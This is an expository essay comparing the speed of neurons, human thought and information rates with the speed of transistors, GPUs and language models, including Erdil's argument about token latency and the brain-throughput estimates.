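
Most published ratios lie between ten thousand and a billion. Some sources give both of the figures they compare. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's calculation, and the neurobiologist Liqun Luo makes a similar one in Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018). *Turing* (2014), a paper on artificial intelligence, compares the reaction times of logic gates and neurons. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (2018), on artificial neurons that communicate by light,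 compares signal speeds. Other sources give only the ratio, including *Brain* (Kish, Granqvist and colleagues, 2014), a paper on how random spikes could carry logic signals, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023).

| Source | Electronic figure | Neural figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | Response and recovery of a tube or transistor, 0.1 to 1 microsecond | Recovery of a neuron, about 15 milliseconds | 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
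| *Turing* (2014) | Switching of a logic gate, a few nanoseconds | Reaction of a neuron, several milliseconds | About 10⁶ (calculated from its figures) |
| Bostrom, in AI Impacts | Clock rate, 2 gigahertz | Peak firing rate, 200 a second | 10⁷ |
| Luo, in Nautilus | 10 billion arithmetic operations a second | 1,000 spikes or synaptic transmissions a second | 10⁷ |
| Kish and colleagues | Clock rate, not stated | Highest firing rate, not stated | 2 × 10⁷ |
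| Farisco and colleagues | Information processing in standard computers | Information processing in the brain | Up to 10⁸ |
| *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* | Speed of light, 3 × 10⁸ metres a second | Signals in the cortex, 2 metres a second | 1.5 × 10⁸ (calculated from its figures) |
| Hendrycks | Microprocessors, no figure | Neurons, no figure | 10⁶ to 10⁹ |

Luo's ratio compares the throughput of a whole computer with the speed of a single neuron. His 10 billion operations a second is more than the clock rate of any personal computer, so it must include operations done in parallel, but his 1,000 a second is for one neuron. He puts the number of connections in the brain at about 100 trillion. If each carried one signal a second, the brain would handle 10¹⁴ signals a second, 10,000 times the computer's number of operations. Luo himself uses this parallelism to explain how the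 brain performs so well. He also notes that some neural signals take less than his limit of a millisecond, such as those that pass directly between cells without a chemical transmitter.

The 10⁸ ratio from Farisco and colleagues is harder to assess because they don't show how they got it. They say that computers work at close to the speed of light, which they give as 3 × 10¹⁰ metres a second. This is a hundred times too high, because the number is correct for centimetres. Dividing it by their top speed for nerve signals, 120 metres a second, gives 250 million, or roughly 10⁸, while the correct speed of light gives 2.5 million. The error may therefore have produced the ratio. The ratio could also come from the psychological timescales they mention, around 100 milliseconds, which are 10⁸ times as long as a nanosecond.

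Hendrycks shows no calculation for his range, but ordinary figures can produce both ends of it. Comparing a nanosecond with a millisecond gives a ratio of a million, and comparing a 2-gigahertz clock with an average firing rate of two spikes a second gives a billion. He chooses a million "to be conservative", which is sensible for comparing components, but he then applies it to thinking.

A clock cycle and a spike are also probably not comparable units. Kish and colleagues use their ratio to argue that the brain must work differently from a computer, and suggest that one spike may carry orders of magnitude more information than a bit. If so, comparing spikes with clock cycles greatly overstates the difference in useful work. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) repeat Bostrom's figures but point out that the brain has no central clock,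 and that clock speed alone doesn't determine a processor's performance.

### The same machine, six different answers

The gap between computers and brains can look much larger or smaller depending on which accurate measurements we compare. The comparisons below all use ordinary figures for both.

| Electronic part | Neural part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory fetch, 100 nanoseconds | Delay at a fast synapse, 150 microseconds | 1,500 |
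| Clock cycle at 2 gigahertz, 0.5 nanoseconds | Delay at a fast synapse, 150 microseconds | 300,000 |
| Signal in optical fibre, 2 × 10⁸ metres a second | Fast axon with myelin, 100 metres a second | 2 million |
| Clock rate, 2 gigahertz | Peak firing rate, 200 a second | 10 million |
| Signal in optical fibre, 2 × 10⁸ metres a second | Thin axon in the cortex, 0.2 metres a second | 1 billion |
| Clock rate, 2 gigahertz | Average firing rate, 1 a second | 2 billion |

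The largest ratio is more than a million times the smallest. The last ratio is the least useful, because a neuron's average firing rate is a poor guide to how quickly it can respond. The first ratio matters more than its size suggests, because it applies whenever a program has to wait for new data at every step. For switching, clock rates and signal speed, "millions of times faster" is a fair round description, and in several cases a conservative one.

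The size of the gap depends especially on which axon is chosen. *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020) says that signals to the muscles can travel at 100 metres a second, but that those between two neurons mostly travel at around 1. Bostrom's figure of 120 metres a second is therefore generous to the brain, but he still finds an enormous difference in how large a system could be if a signal had to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. A brain would have to fit into about 0.11 cubic metres, a sphere some 60 centimetres across. Faster signals can allow a machine to be larger instead of quicker, so an electronic system could be about the size of a dwarf planet.

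*Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* makes a similar calculation for a flat network. Light travels 150 million times as fast as the paper's figure for signals in the cortex, so in the same time it can reach an area 2 × 10¹⁶ times as large. Each artificial neuron takes up 10,000 times the area of a biological one, so this larger area can hold about a trillion times as many neurons.

### How much faster could circuits become?

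Because heat limits present chips, the energy each operation uses largely determines how much faster they could run. Switching a capacitance of half a femtofarad at 0.7 volts uses about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per cycle (CV²). A brain that uses 20 watts to handle 10¹⁴ synaptic signals a second uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per signal, or about 800 times as much. This is only a rough estimate, since not all of the brain's energy goes into signals, and one synaptic signal may do more than one transistor. A complete arithmetic operation involves many transistors, so it uses more energy than a single switching cycle. A chip that draws 700 watts and does 10¹⁵ operations a second, as some AI chips of the early 2020s could, uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation.

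In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat,

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) cites a 2012 experiment in *Nature* that verified the principle. The limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in theory use less.

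The switching energy above is about 85,000 times Landauer's limit, but an ordinary chip could not operate at that limit. Its transistors would make constant errors, because random heat could flip them. A switch that uses energy E has a roughly e^(−E/kT) chance of error. A chip with 10 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second performs about 10²⁷ switches in three years. To keep the expected number of errors below one, each switch needs about 62 kT, or roughly 90 times Landauer's limit. The switching energy could therefore fall about a thousandfold.

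If engineers cut the energy per operation a thousandfold and used the whole saving to increase speed, a 2-gigahertz chip could run at 2,000 gigahertz and produce the same heat. But gate delays and signal travel time would still limit the clock. Each cycle would last half a picosecond, so in a chain of 16 gates, each gate would have to switch in about 0.03 picoseconds, compared with about 7 now. Light travels only 0.15 millimetres in half a picosecond, so a signal could not cross an ordinary chip in one cycle.

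Quantum physics limits how fast a system can change. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* gives the shortest time in which a system with energy E can change from one distinct state to another as πħ/2E, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. For one electronvolt, the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, that time is about a femtosecond, roughly 7,000 times shorter than the switching time of 7 picoseconds. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will reach such limits, though working quantum computers have reached some of them in restricted settings.

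Some devices are already much faster than ordinary processors. Briggs's *Should We Worry Artificial Neurons Can Now Compute Faster Than The Human Brain?* comments on a report in *Nature* about artificial neurons made from magnetic Josephson junctions, which are superconducting switches. They ran at over 100 gigahertz, or 500 million times Bostrom's peak rate for neurons. That is the speed of a device, and its inventors had not yet built the systems as complex as the brain that they hoped to build. Superconducting circuits also usually have to run within a few degrees of absolute zero, where removing one watt of heat takes hundreds of watts of refrigeration.

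## How fast is human thought?

Helmholtz had shown that nerve signals take measurable time, and in the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders extended the idea to decisions. He compared three tasks. In the first, a person makes one fixed response to one known signal, such as pressing a key when a lamp lights up. In the second, several signals can appear but the person responds to only one, so they have to tell the signals apart. In the third, every signal has its own response, so the person also has to choose what to do.

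Donders then subtracted one time from another. If the three tasks took 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds, telling the signals apart would account for 40 milliseconds and choosing a response for 50. The subtraction works only if adding a mental step leaves the others unchanged. It would give the wrong times if, say, people prepared a movement less fully when they might not have to make it.

People take about a fifth of a second to react to a light in the simplest task. A nerve signal moving at 100 metres a second travels a metre in 10 milliseconds, so the eye, the synapses, the summing of inputs and the muscles must take up most of the time.

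People take longer to choose when they have more options. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever lamp lit up, out of two to ten lamps. Their reaction times rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so going from four lamps to eight added about as much time as going from two to four. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment and measured the choices in bits. A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice between two lamps takes one bit, among four takes two, and among eight takes three. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate at about 5 bits a second, which means each doubling of the number of lamps adds about 200 milliseconds.

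### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, applied the same measure to many other activities. They asked how uncertain an observer would be about what a person will do in the next second. If the possible actions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

One of eight equally likely actions gives 3 bits, and an action that is certain gives none. The number of bits depends on which actions count as different. An observer who timed every keystroke to the microsecond would find far more variety than one who noted only the letters, so Zheng and Meister set a task and count only the differences that matter to it. They then subtract any uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the task and everything the person has done so far, because they regard it as noise. The rest is the person's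 information throughput.

Typing shows how this works. An expert who copies a text at 120 words a minute types two words a second. A keyboard with 26 letters and a space offers 27 options, or nearly 5 bits per keystroke, which would suggest a rate of about 48 bits a second. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about 1 bit. The rate is then

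2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

Typists rely on the predictability of ordinary text and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Meister told The Transmitter that in the next second a typist could produce any one of about 1,000 different strings of letters. That is about 10 bits per second, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

The low rate doesn't seem to be due to slow fingers. In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million things (2²⁰), so a player who thinks of one in two seconds makes a 20-bit choice at 10 bits a second, without moving. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded have to study it first, which separates perception from movement. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds,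 so he took in about 12 bits a second. Solvers tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it.

| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing between lamps | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10 to 12 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
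| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects in a half-second glimpse | 30 to 50 |

These are Zheng and Meister's figures, and 10 bits a second is a round number for a range of 5 to 50. Some of the figures are doubtful. For the video game Tetris they give about 7 bits a second, based on at most 36 ways to place a piece and three or four pieces a second. But a choice among 36 equally likely options is 5.2 bits, so the rate should be 16 to 21 bits a second. They seem to have multiplied the options by the number of pieces before taking the logarithm instead of after. The corrected rate is still within about a factor of two of 10.

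The figures for speech and reading are probably too high. The 39 bits a second for speech counts information in the sounds, much of which a listener could predict from the words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), a paper on comparing animal communication with speech, cites an estimate of about 13 bits a second at the level of words. Zheng and Meister get the same number from a comfortable narration speed of 160 words a minute. Their range for reading comes from how many letters the eye covers each time it pauses, and implies 336 to 540 words a minute. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) cites an average of only 238 words a minute for silent reading of non-fiction, which at 1 bit per character comes to about 20 bits a second. (The same paper puts reading at 190 bits a second, but it counts every character as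 the eight bits a computer might use to store it.)

Other methods also give low rates. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. They estimated that cognitive control, which selects what we attend to, handles 3 to 4 bits a second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports about 5 to 6 bits a second for pointing with a mouse. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists an older estimate of 40 bits a second for conscious processing and another of 52 for cognition, and describes the figure of 10 as contested. All these rates are tiny compared with what the senses take in.

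### A billion bits from the senses

Zheng and Meister estimate the input from the cones, the cells in the eye that handle daylight and colour vision. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise, and can change about 20 times a second. This gives each cone a capacity of 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in one eye a combined capacity of about 1.6 billion. Rounding the total to a billion and dividing it by the 10 bits a second that people use gives a ratio of 100 million. The Caltech press release *Thinking Slowly* quotes Meister as saying that the senses take in a trillion bits, a thousand times the figure in his paper.

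The cones could transmit a billion bits a second under ideal conditions, but in an ordinary scene neighbouring cones receive much the same light, so most of their signals are predictable. The retina also compresses the image before sending it to the brain. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* estimates it at 10 million. Calculating the ratio from the optic nerve instead of the cones would reduce it to between one million and ten million, which would still need explaining.

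Zheng and Meister argue that unreliable neurons can't explain why human thought is so slow. A typical neuron transmits about 2 bits per spike, so a single cell in the cortex that fires a few times a second could carry information as fast as the whole person produces it. They also doubt that the brain keeps most of its neurons as spares. A small stroke in the visual cortex can blind a person in part of the visual field, which should not happen if other cells could take over.

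Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister attribute much of the gap between the speed of the senses and the speed of thought to the brain's shift from parallel to serial processing. The visual cortex processes all parts of an image at once, in about 10,000 similar modules. But when people have to do two tasks at once, the second waits until the first is partly finished. Psychologists call this wait the psychological refractory period, which is unrelated to the refractory period of a neuron. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second.

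It is harder to explain why people can't follow more than one train of thought at once. Zheng and Meister suggest that the earliest brains steered animals towards food, and an animal can only go one way at a time. Human thought may have inherited this limit. That might explain how the limit arose, but not why it has lasted, since the cortex seems to have plenty of neurons for more than one train of thought. In one realistic computer model, a circuit of 2,000 neurons can make simple decisions, and hundreds of these circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Zheng and Meister speculate that the remaining neurons may be switching between thousands of small tasks, but they regard the question as open.

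### What the measure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the findings on conscious tasks were "airtight". But he thought the total would be much higher if it included the unconscious control of movements such as walking. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the subject, tried a calculation of this kind. It assumed 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, sampled 10 times a second. Each position represents about 3.3 bits, so the total is about 465 bits a second.

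Paradromics' figure of 465 bits is too high for the same reason that 48 bits a second is too high for typing. Most of the bits are predictable, because joints move together and an arm is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second earlier. But Sauerbrei's point doesn't depend on the exact number. A person who walks across a room while talking is controlling many muscles at once, but Zheng and Meister would count only the few choices that affect the task.

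Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly in learning. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex adapted. Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens had to learn only that edges lay within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which takes about 2 bits. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that the brain unconsciously stores a billion bits a second, but it doesn't show how much information the brain needs to keep the body upright. Ten bits a second is therefore the wrong figure to compare with a walking robot's processing rate, though it may suit a comparison with a program that answers questions.

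Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the low rate and explains it by what the measure counts. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn. The fingers must find their positions, grip the cube and correct small errors, but these movements carry out a decision that Zheng and Meister have already counted. A short sentence can likewise express a great deal because the speaker and listener already share a language and a situation.

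Jiang also points out that the evidence comes from behaviour, so it can't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the head. Zheng and Meister think belief in such a stream is an illusion. They call it the "Musk illusion", after Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink partly because he thought fingers were too slow for communicating with computers. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could just as well use a telephone. The cube solvers and the game of twenty questions support their view, but even there the person eventually has to show or say what they had in mind, so none of these measurements would detect thoughts that never affect an action.

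There is also evidence against a fixed human rate. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, argue that earlier studies found a constant rate because those studies used simple choices. Lam and Zénon instead studied people following a moving target, and separated the movements people could plan from the corrections they made when the target surprised them. The information in the corrections rose as the task became harder, so a person who produces 5 bits a second in an easy task may not be working at full capacity.

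None of these rates measures how much thinking goes into a choice. A chess player who picks one of 32 equally likely moves after thinking for three minutes produces 5 bits in 180 seconds, or less than 0.03 bits a second. A typist's rate is more than 300 times higher, but that doesn't mean the chess player thinks 300 times more slowly.

### Computing and communicating

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, made a similar distinction seven years before Zheng and Meister. In *Living Together* (2017), he cites an estimate that people communicate at no more than 60 bits a second when they talk or read. He divides an intelligence's computing power by the rate at which it can communicate and calls the result the embodiment factor.

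| | Desktop computer | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, operations a second | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
| Communicating, bits a second | 10⁹ | 100 |
| Ratio | 10 | 10¹⁶ |

Lawrence rounds the 60 bits up to 100 in this table. Using Zheng and Meister's 10 bits instead would raise the human ratio to 10¹⁷. The computing figure is much less certain, and Lawrence puts a question mark beside it. It is an estimate of the computing power a full simulation of the brain would need, which may far exceed the brain's own. If the true figure were a million times smaller, the human ratio would still be 10¹⁰, a billion times that of the desktop computer.

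Lawrence compares the human mind to a racing car engine in a car with bicycle tyres, because people can share only a tiny part of what they compute. They therefore have to work out what others know and want, and choose their words carefully. His figures suggest that computers have a much larger advantage in communicating than in thinking. A desktop computer can send a billion bits a second, ten million times the human rate in his table, but it does only a hundred-millionth as many operations as he estimates the brain does.

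### A hundred steps in half a second

The speed of neurons limits how the brain can do all this computing. A person can recognise a familiar face and press a button in about half a second. If each neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to collect its inputs and affect the next one, the longest possible chain of steps is

500 milliseconds ÷ 5 milliseconds = 100

The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard drew attention to this limit in 1982, and it became known as the hundred-step rule. An ordinary computer program for recognising faces may run millions of instructions one after another. The brain is too slow to do that many steps in sequence, so it must do much work in parallel at each step.

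The 5-millisecond figure is approximate, since some circuits in the cortex are faster and others far slower. The eye and the muscles also use part of the half second, which leaves less for the brain. *Artificial Stupidity*, an article on human limits that machines might copy, says the brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image. At 5 milliseconds per step, that allows at most 20 steps.

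A hundred steps may still involve an enormous amount of work, because billions of neurons can take part in each one. The rule also doesn't limit slower kinds of thought to a hundred steps. An hour has room for 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds, and long division takes many steps done in order. But the rule does show that recognising a face can't require a long chain of neural steps, so the brain can't be using a method that needs a million serial steps.

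### Which human speed to compare with a machine

Tokens are the obvious unit for comparing human speeds with those of language models. Assuming three quarters of a word per token, dividing words per minute by 45 gives tokens per second. The last column below assumes five characters per word and uses Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character.

| Activity | Words a minute | Tokens a second | Bits a second |
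|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking through an experimental brain implant | 62 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 2.7 | 10 |
| Clear narration | 160 | 3.6 | 13 |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | 20 |
| Silent reading, fiction | 260 | 5.8 | 22 |
| Skimming, with poorer comprehension | 700 | 16 | 58 |

Reading speed is the right figure for judging whether a person has to wait for a chatbot's words. A model that writes 10 tokens a second is faster than most people can read. Speaking or typing speed is fairer for comparing how fast people and machines produce language, but only when the person already knows what to say or is copying a text.

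Reaction time is a useful measure for tasks in which one quick response matters, such as braking for a pedestrian. For these tasks, the person and the computer should both be timed from the event to the response. Comparing a person's whole reaction, including the time taken by the eye and the foot, with a computer's calculation time alone would be misleading.

The thinking speed-up depends on how long a person and a machine each take to finish the same task to the same standard. Suppose an editor spends an hour writing a 300-word summary of a long report. The summary is about 400 tokens, so she produces 0.11 tokens a second, although she may be able to type 2.7. A machine that writes an equally good summary in 40 seconds is 90 times faster. It produces 10 tokens a second, which is less than four times her typing speed, so a comparison with typing would miss most of its advantage. If she has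 to spend half an hour correcting the machine's summary, the work takes a little over half an hour in all, and the advantage falls from 90-fold to slightly less than twofold.

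## Would a mind made of faster parts think faster?

To do the work of a brain, a machine needs some number of electronic steps for each neural step. If it has enough circuits, the steps that can run side by side add very little to the delay, and only the serial steps count. Its thinking speed-up is then

speed-up = time of one neural step ÷ (serial electronic steps × time of one electronic step)

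Physiologists have measured how fast neurons work, and engineers have measured how fast circuits work, but nobody knows how many serial steps thinking would take. Whether faster parts would produce faster thought depends on that number, and on whether anyone could afford enough circuits to run everything else in parallel.

### The 10,000-fold calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares put 1,000 into this formula. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they take a fast neuron to fire 100 times a second, or once every 10 milliseconds. A transistor that switches a billion times a second takes a nanosecond each time. This gives

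10 milliseconds ÷ (1,000 × 1 nanosecond) = 10,000

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their figure of 1,000 transistor changes per spike by starting from a deliberately naive machine brain, in which each neuron is either firing or silent. One group of transistors holds the current pattern of firing, and fixed circuits work out the next pattern from it. This device would run at the speed of its transistors. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it probably wouldn't do the work of a brain, because real spikes rise and fall at different rates, and that it couldn't learn, because its rules are part of its wiring. They therefore imagine hundreds of transistors that record the strength of each spike and have to change 1,000 times in a row, as if the spike went through 999 interactions, each affecting the next. They think this allows far more steps than a spike is likely to need.

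The calculation leaves out the step that determines whether a neuron fires, but there is good reason to expect a short chain there too. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses, a circuit can add the inputs in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total in 14 rounds. Adding the inputs one after another would take nearly 10,000 steps. The number of additions is the same either way, but the circuit does all the additions in each round at once.

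Simulating the timing of a neuron's inputs makes the chain of sequential steps longer. An input fades over many milliseconds, so its effect depends on when it arrives. Many simulations therefore advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each starting from the result of the last. Covering 10 milliseconds takes 100 steps. If each step took 100 clock cycles, the chain would be 10,000 cycles long and the speed-up would fall to a factor of 1,000.

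The result also depends on what counts as a step. All the figures below assume a neural step of 10 milliseconds.

| Serial electronic steps | Time for each | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 picoseconds (one logic gate) | 400,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 nanosecond (one clock cycle) | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 nanosecond | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 nanoseconds (one fetch from main memory) | 100 |
| 10 million | 1 nanosecond | 1 |

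Some neurons fire several hundred times a second, and at 500 spikes a second each speed-up would be a fifth as large. Even then, a machine with dedicated circuits for every neuron would lose its whole advantage only if it needed an enormous number of serial steps. A machine that waited for main memory at every step would lose most of its advantage.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that digital minds could reach the 10,000-fold speedup "using only computing hardware that already exists in 2025". Transistors that fast exist, but nobody has wired them into a brain of this kind, and the chips that run AI models work quite differently.

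### Why a fast chip takes 20 milliseconds

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), whose clocks tick about once a nanosecond. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), AI researcher Ege Erdil points out that a GPU does nothing useful in a single nanosecond.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers, multiplies it by a large table of learned numbers called weights (a matrix multiplication), and passes the result to the next layer. On Nvidia's A100 chip, fetching data from the nearest cache takes about 30 clock cycles, and fetching it from the next one takes 200 to 350. Because of these waits and the time software needs to start each operation, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or some 6,300 cycles. One large enough to keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy takes at least 100 microseconds.

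A large model has around 100 layers, and each contains at least two matrix multiplications that have to happen one after the other. The delay for one token is therefore

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

which allows 50 tokens a second. This is the limit for a single text, however many others the chip works on at the same time. Erdil describes this as not too far from human reading speed. It is about nine times the average speed for silent reading of non-fiction, and nearly 20 times the speed of an expert typist. Either way, it is nowhere near the ten million that comes from dividing a clock rate by a firing rate.

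These figures describe the hardware of 2024. Each multiplication takes 100 microseconds when the chip is kept busy, and a company willing to leave most of its arithmetic circuits idle could go faster. At Erdil's floor of 4.5 microseconds, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second, 22 times as many as at 100 microseconds. Engineers can lower the floor itself by shortening the waits that make it up. Some services were already well past 50 tokens a second by 2025.

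### A circuit for every connection

Several people replying to Erdil on the forum LessWrong accepted his account of present chips but thought the important claim was about future machines. One of them expected that AI systems would eventually be able to found and run a company 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Such a system would look up tax law, write job advertisements and redesign the product at that speed, except when it had to wait for other people. Erdil thought that AI could come to outpace people in roughly this way, through better software and more computing power. He objected to inferring this from clock rates, as he said Yudkowsky had done in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

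An engineer who works on AI chips defended the clock rate as a guide to what dedicated hardware could do. A GPU has far fewer multipliers than a large model has weights, so each multiplier has to handle many weights in turn and wait for them to arrive from memory. The engineer imagined a machine with a separate multiplier for every weight. By the engineer's estimate, Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, has about 564,000 multipliers. A model with 175 billion weights would need 310,000 times as many multipliers and as much silicon. At about 1,000 square millimetres per chip, that is roughly 310 square metres, larger than a tennis court.

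The engineer estimated that such a machine would run one to two million times faster than a brain. A more detailed version of the argument in the same discussion shows that this is optimistic. It assumes that the neural part of a human reaction takes 187 milliseconds and that neurons work in steps of one millisecond, which gives 187 steps. If the machine needs 10 clock cycles per step, it needs 1,870 cycles in total. To be a million times faster than the brain, it would have to complete them in 187 nanoseconds, which requires a clock rate of 10 gigahertz. At the H100's rate of 1.755 gigahertz, they would take just over a microsecond, so the machine would still be about 175,000 times faster.

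Erdil replied that the speed of light would limit a very large machine. He considered a chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers, which would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a single clock could synchronize the whole chip at no more than about 300 kilohertz. That is 300 times faster than a brain that works in steps of a millisecond, but the limit would be lower if signals had to make several trips per cycle. The engineer answered that nobody would use a single clock. Designers would divide the machine into thousands of chips, each with its own fast clock, and let signals between distant chips take more cycles. Erdil thought the delay for each token would be much the same.

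The machine's speed depends heavily on its layout. Suppose the 2 square kilometres held 100 layers side by side, each about 140 metres across. A signal in optical fibre would cross one layer in 0.7 microseconds and all of them in about 70. At 10 cycles a layer, the circuits would add less than a microsecond in total. Under the hundred-step rule, the brain takes half a second for 100 steps, so the machine would still be about 7,000 times faster. This assumes the work passes through the layers in one direction. Many of the brain's connections run backwards or between distant regions, and copying them would make signals travel further.

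Cost is a more immediate obstacle than the speed of light. While one layer works on a token, the circuits for the other 99 are idle for that text. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build the machine, because slower chips that share their circuits among many weights and many customers earn more from the same silicon and power.

### Do more capable machines get slower?

Erdil also argued that speed tends to fall as a system becomes more general. Computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do, but by his estimate they write text only about 20 times faster. GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5 but produced tokens more slowly. Removing layers from a language model makes it faster but makes its answers worse. Computers' lead at arithmetic is therefore a poor guide to how fast they would do research, which may need a much longer chain of steps.

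In reply, one reader claimed that as soon as machines could do a task at all, they had done it far faster than people. Erdil offered chess as a counterexample. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Erdil thought that an ordinary computer of the time would have needed orders of magnitude more time than the best humans to play as well as they did. Another reader doubted that even this much extra time would have been enough, because the number of positions to search grows exponentially and personal computers had little memory.

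People usually don't say a machine can do a task until it does it well in a reasonable time, so slow successes are easy to overlook. Erdil accepted that machines often go from much slower than people to much faster in a short time. But if that happens because programmers find better methods and buy more computing power, it doesn't show that the first machine to do a new kind of thinking will do it quickly.

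### How much computing does a brain do?

Erdil prefers to compare throughput. He estimates that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, roughly the same as one H100 GPU. On this basis he denies that the language models of 2024 thought faster than people in any meaningful sense. Eight billion people would together do 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second, and he thinks machines could be called faster in an important sense if they did orders of magnitude more than that.

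The figure of 10¹⁵ is very uncertain. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and at average firing rates of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second they pass on between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁴ signals a second. If one arithmetic operation can stand in for one signal, the brain does the equivalent of that many operations a second. If each signal takes 100 operations, because synapses change with use and a neuron's branches process their inputs separately, the total is between 10¹⁵ and 2 × 10¹⁶.

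Simulations need more computation, partly because they usually update every neuron at every time step, even when no signal has reached it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that a simplified model of a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Lawrence's figure for a full simulation was 10¹⁸. The estimates differ by a factor of up to 100,000, mainly because nobody knows how much of what a neuron does matters to thought.

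Even an exact figure for throughput would not give the speed of a single train of thought. A 2024 language model used between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token, so by Erdil's figures the brain has enough computing power to produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. No person can write nearly that fast, because people can't use their neurons to run a language model.

One of Erdil's critics added that operations per second measures different things in chips and brains. It counts the results a user can get from a chip but estimates the activity inside a brain, and a program might reach the same answer as the brain with far less work. By this estimate, a person who spends 100 seconds multiplying two large numbers uses 10¹⁷ operations, while a processor needs only a few. Erdil replied that the abilities of neural networks depend closely on how much computing goes into them, so the measure is still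 useful even if imperfect.

The same critic thought power was a safer basis for comparison. A processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre of silicon and a brain about 0.01, so silicon can use 100,000 times as much power in the same space. But silicon is also less efficient. By Erdil's figures, an H100 uses 700 watts for the operations that a brain does on 20, which is 35 times as much. Dividing 100,000 by 35 gives silicon about 2,900 times as many operations per second as the same volume of brain. This suggests that chips could far outpace brains, but it is another measure of throughput, and it leaves out the memory and cooling equipment around the silicon.

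### How fast simulated brains run

Copying a brain into a computer and timing it would be a more direct way to test whether faster parts make a faster mind. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, and Zanichelli and colleagues follow them in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer would have the memory or report that it had none.

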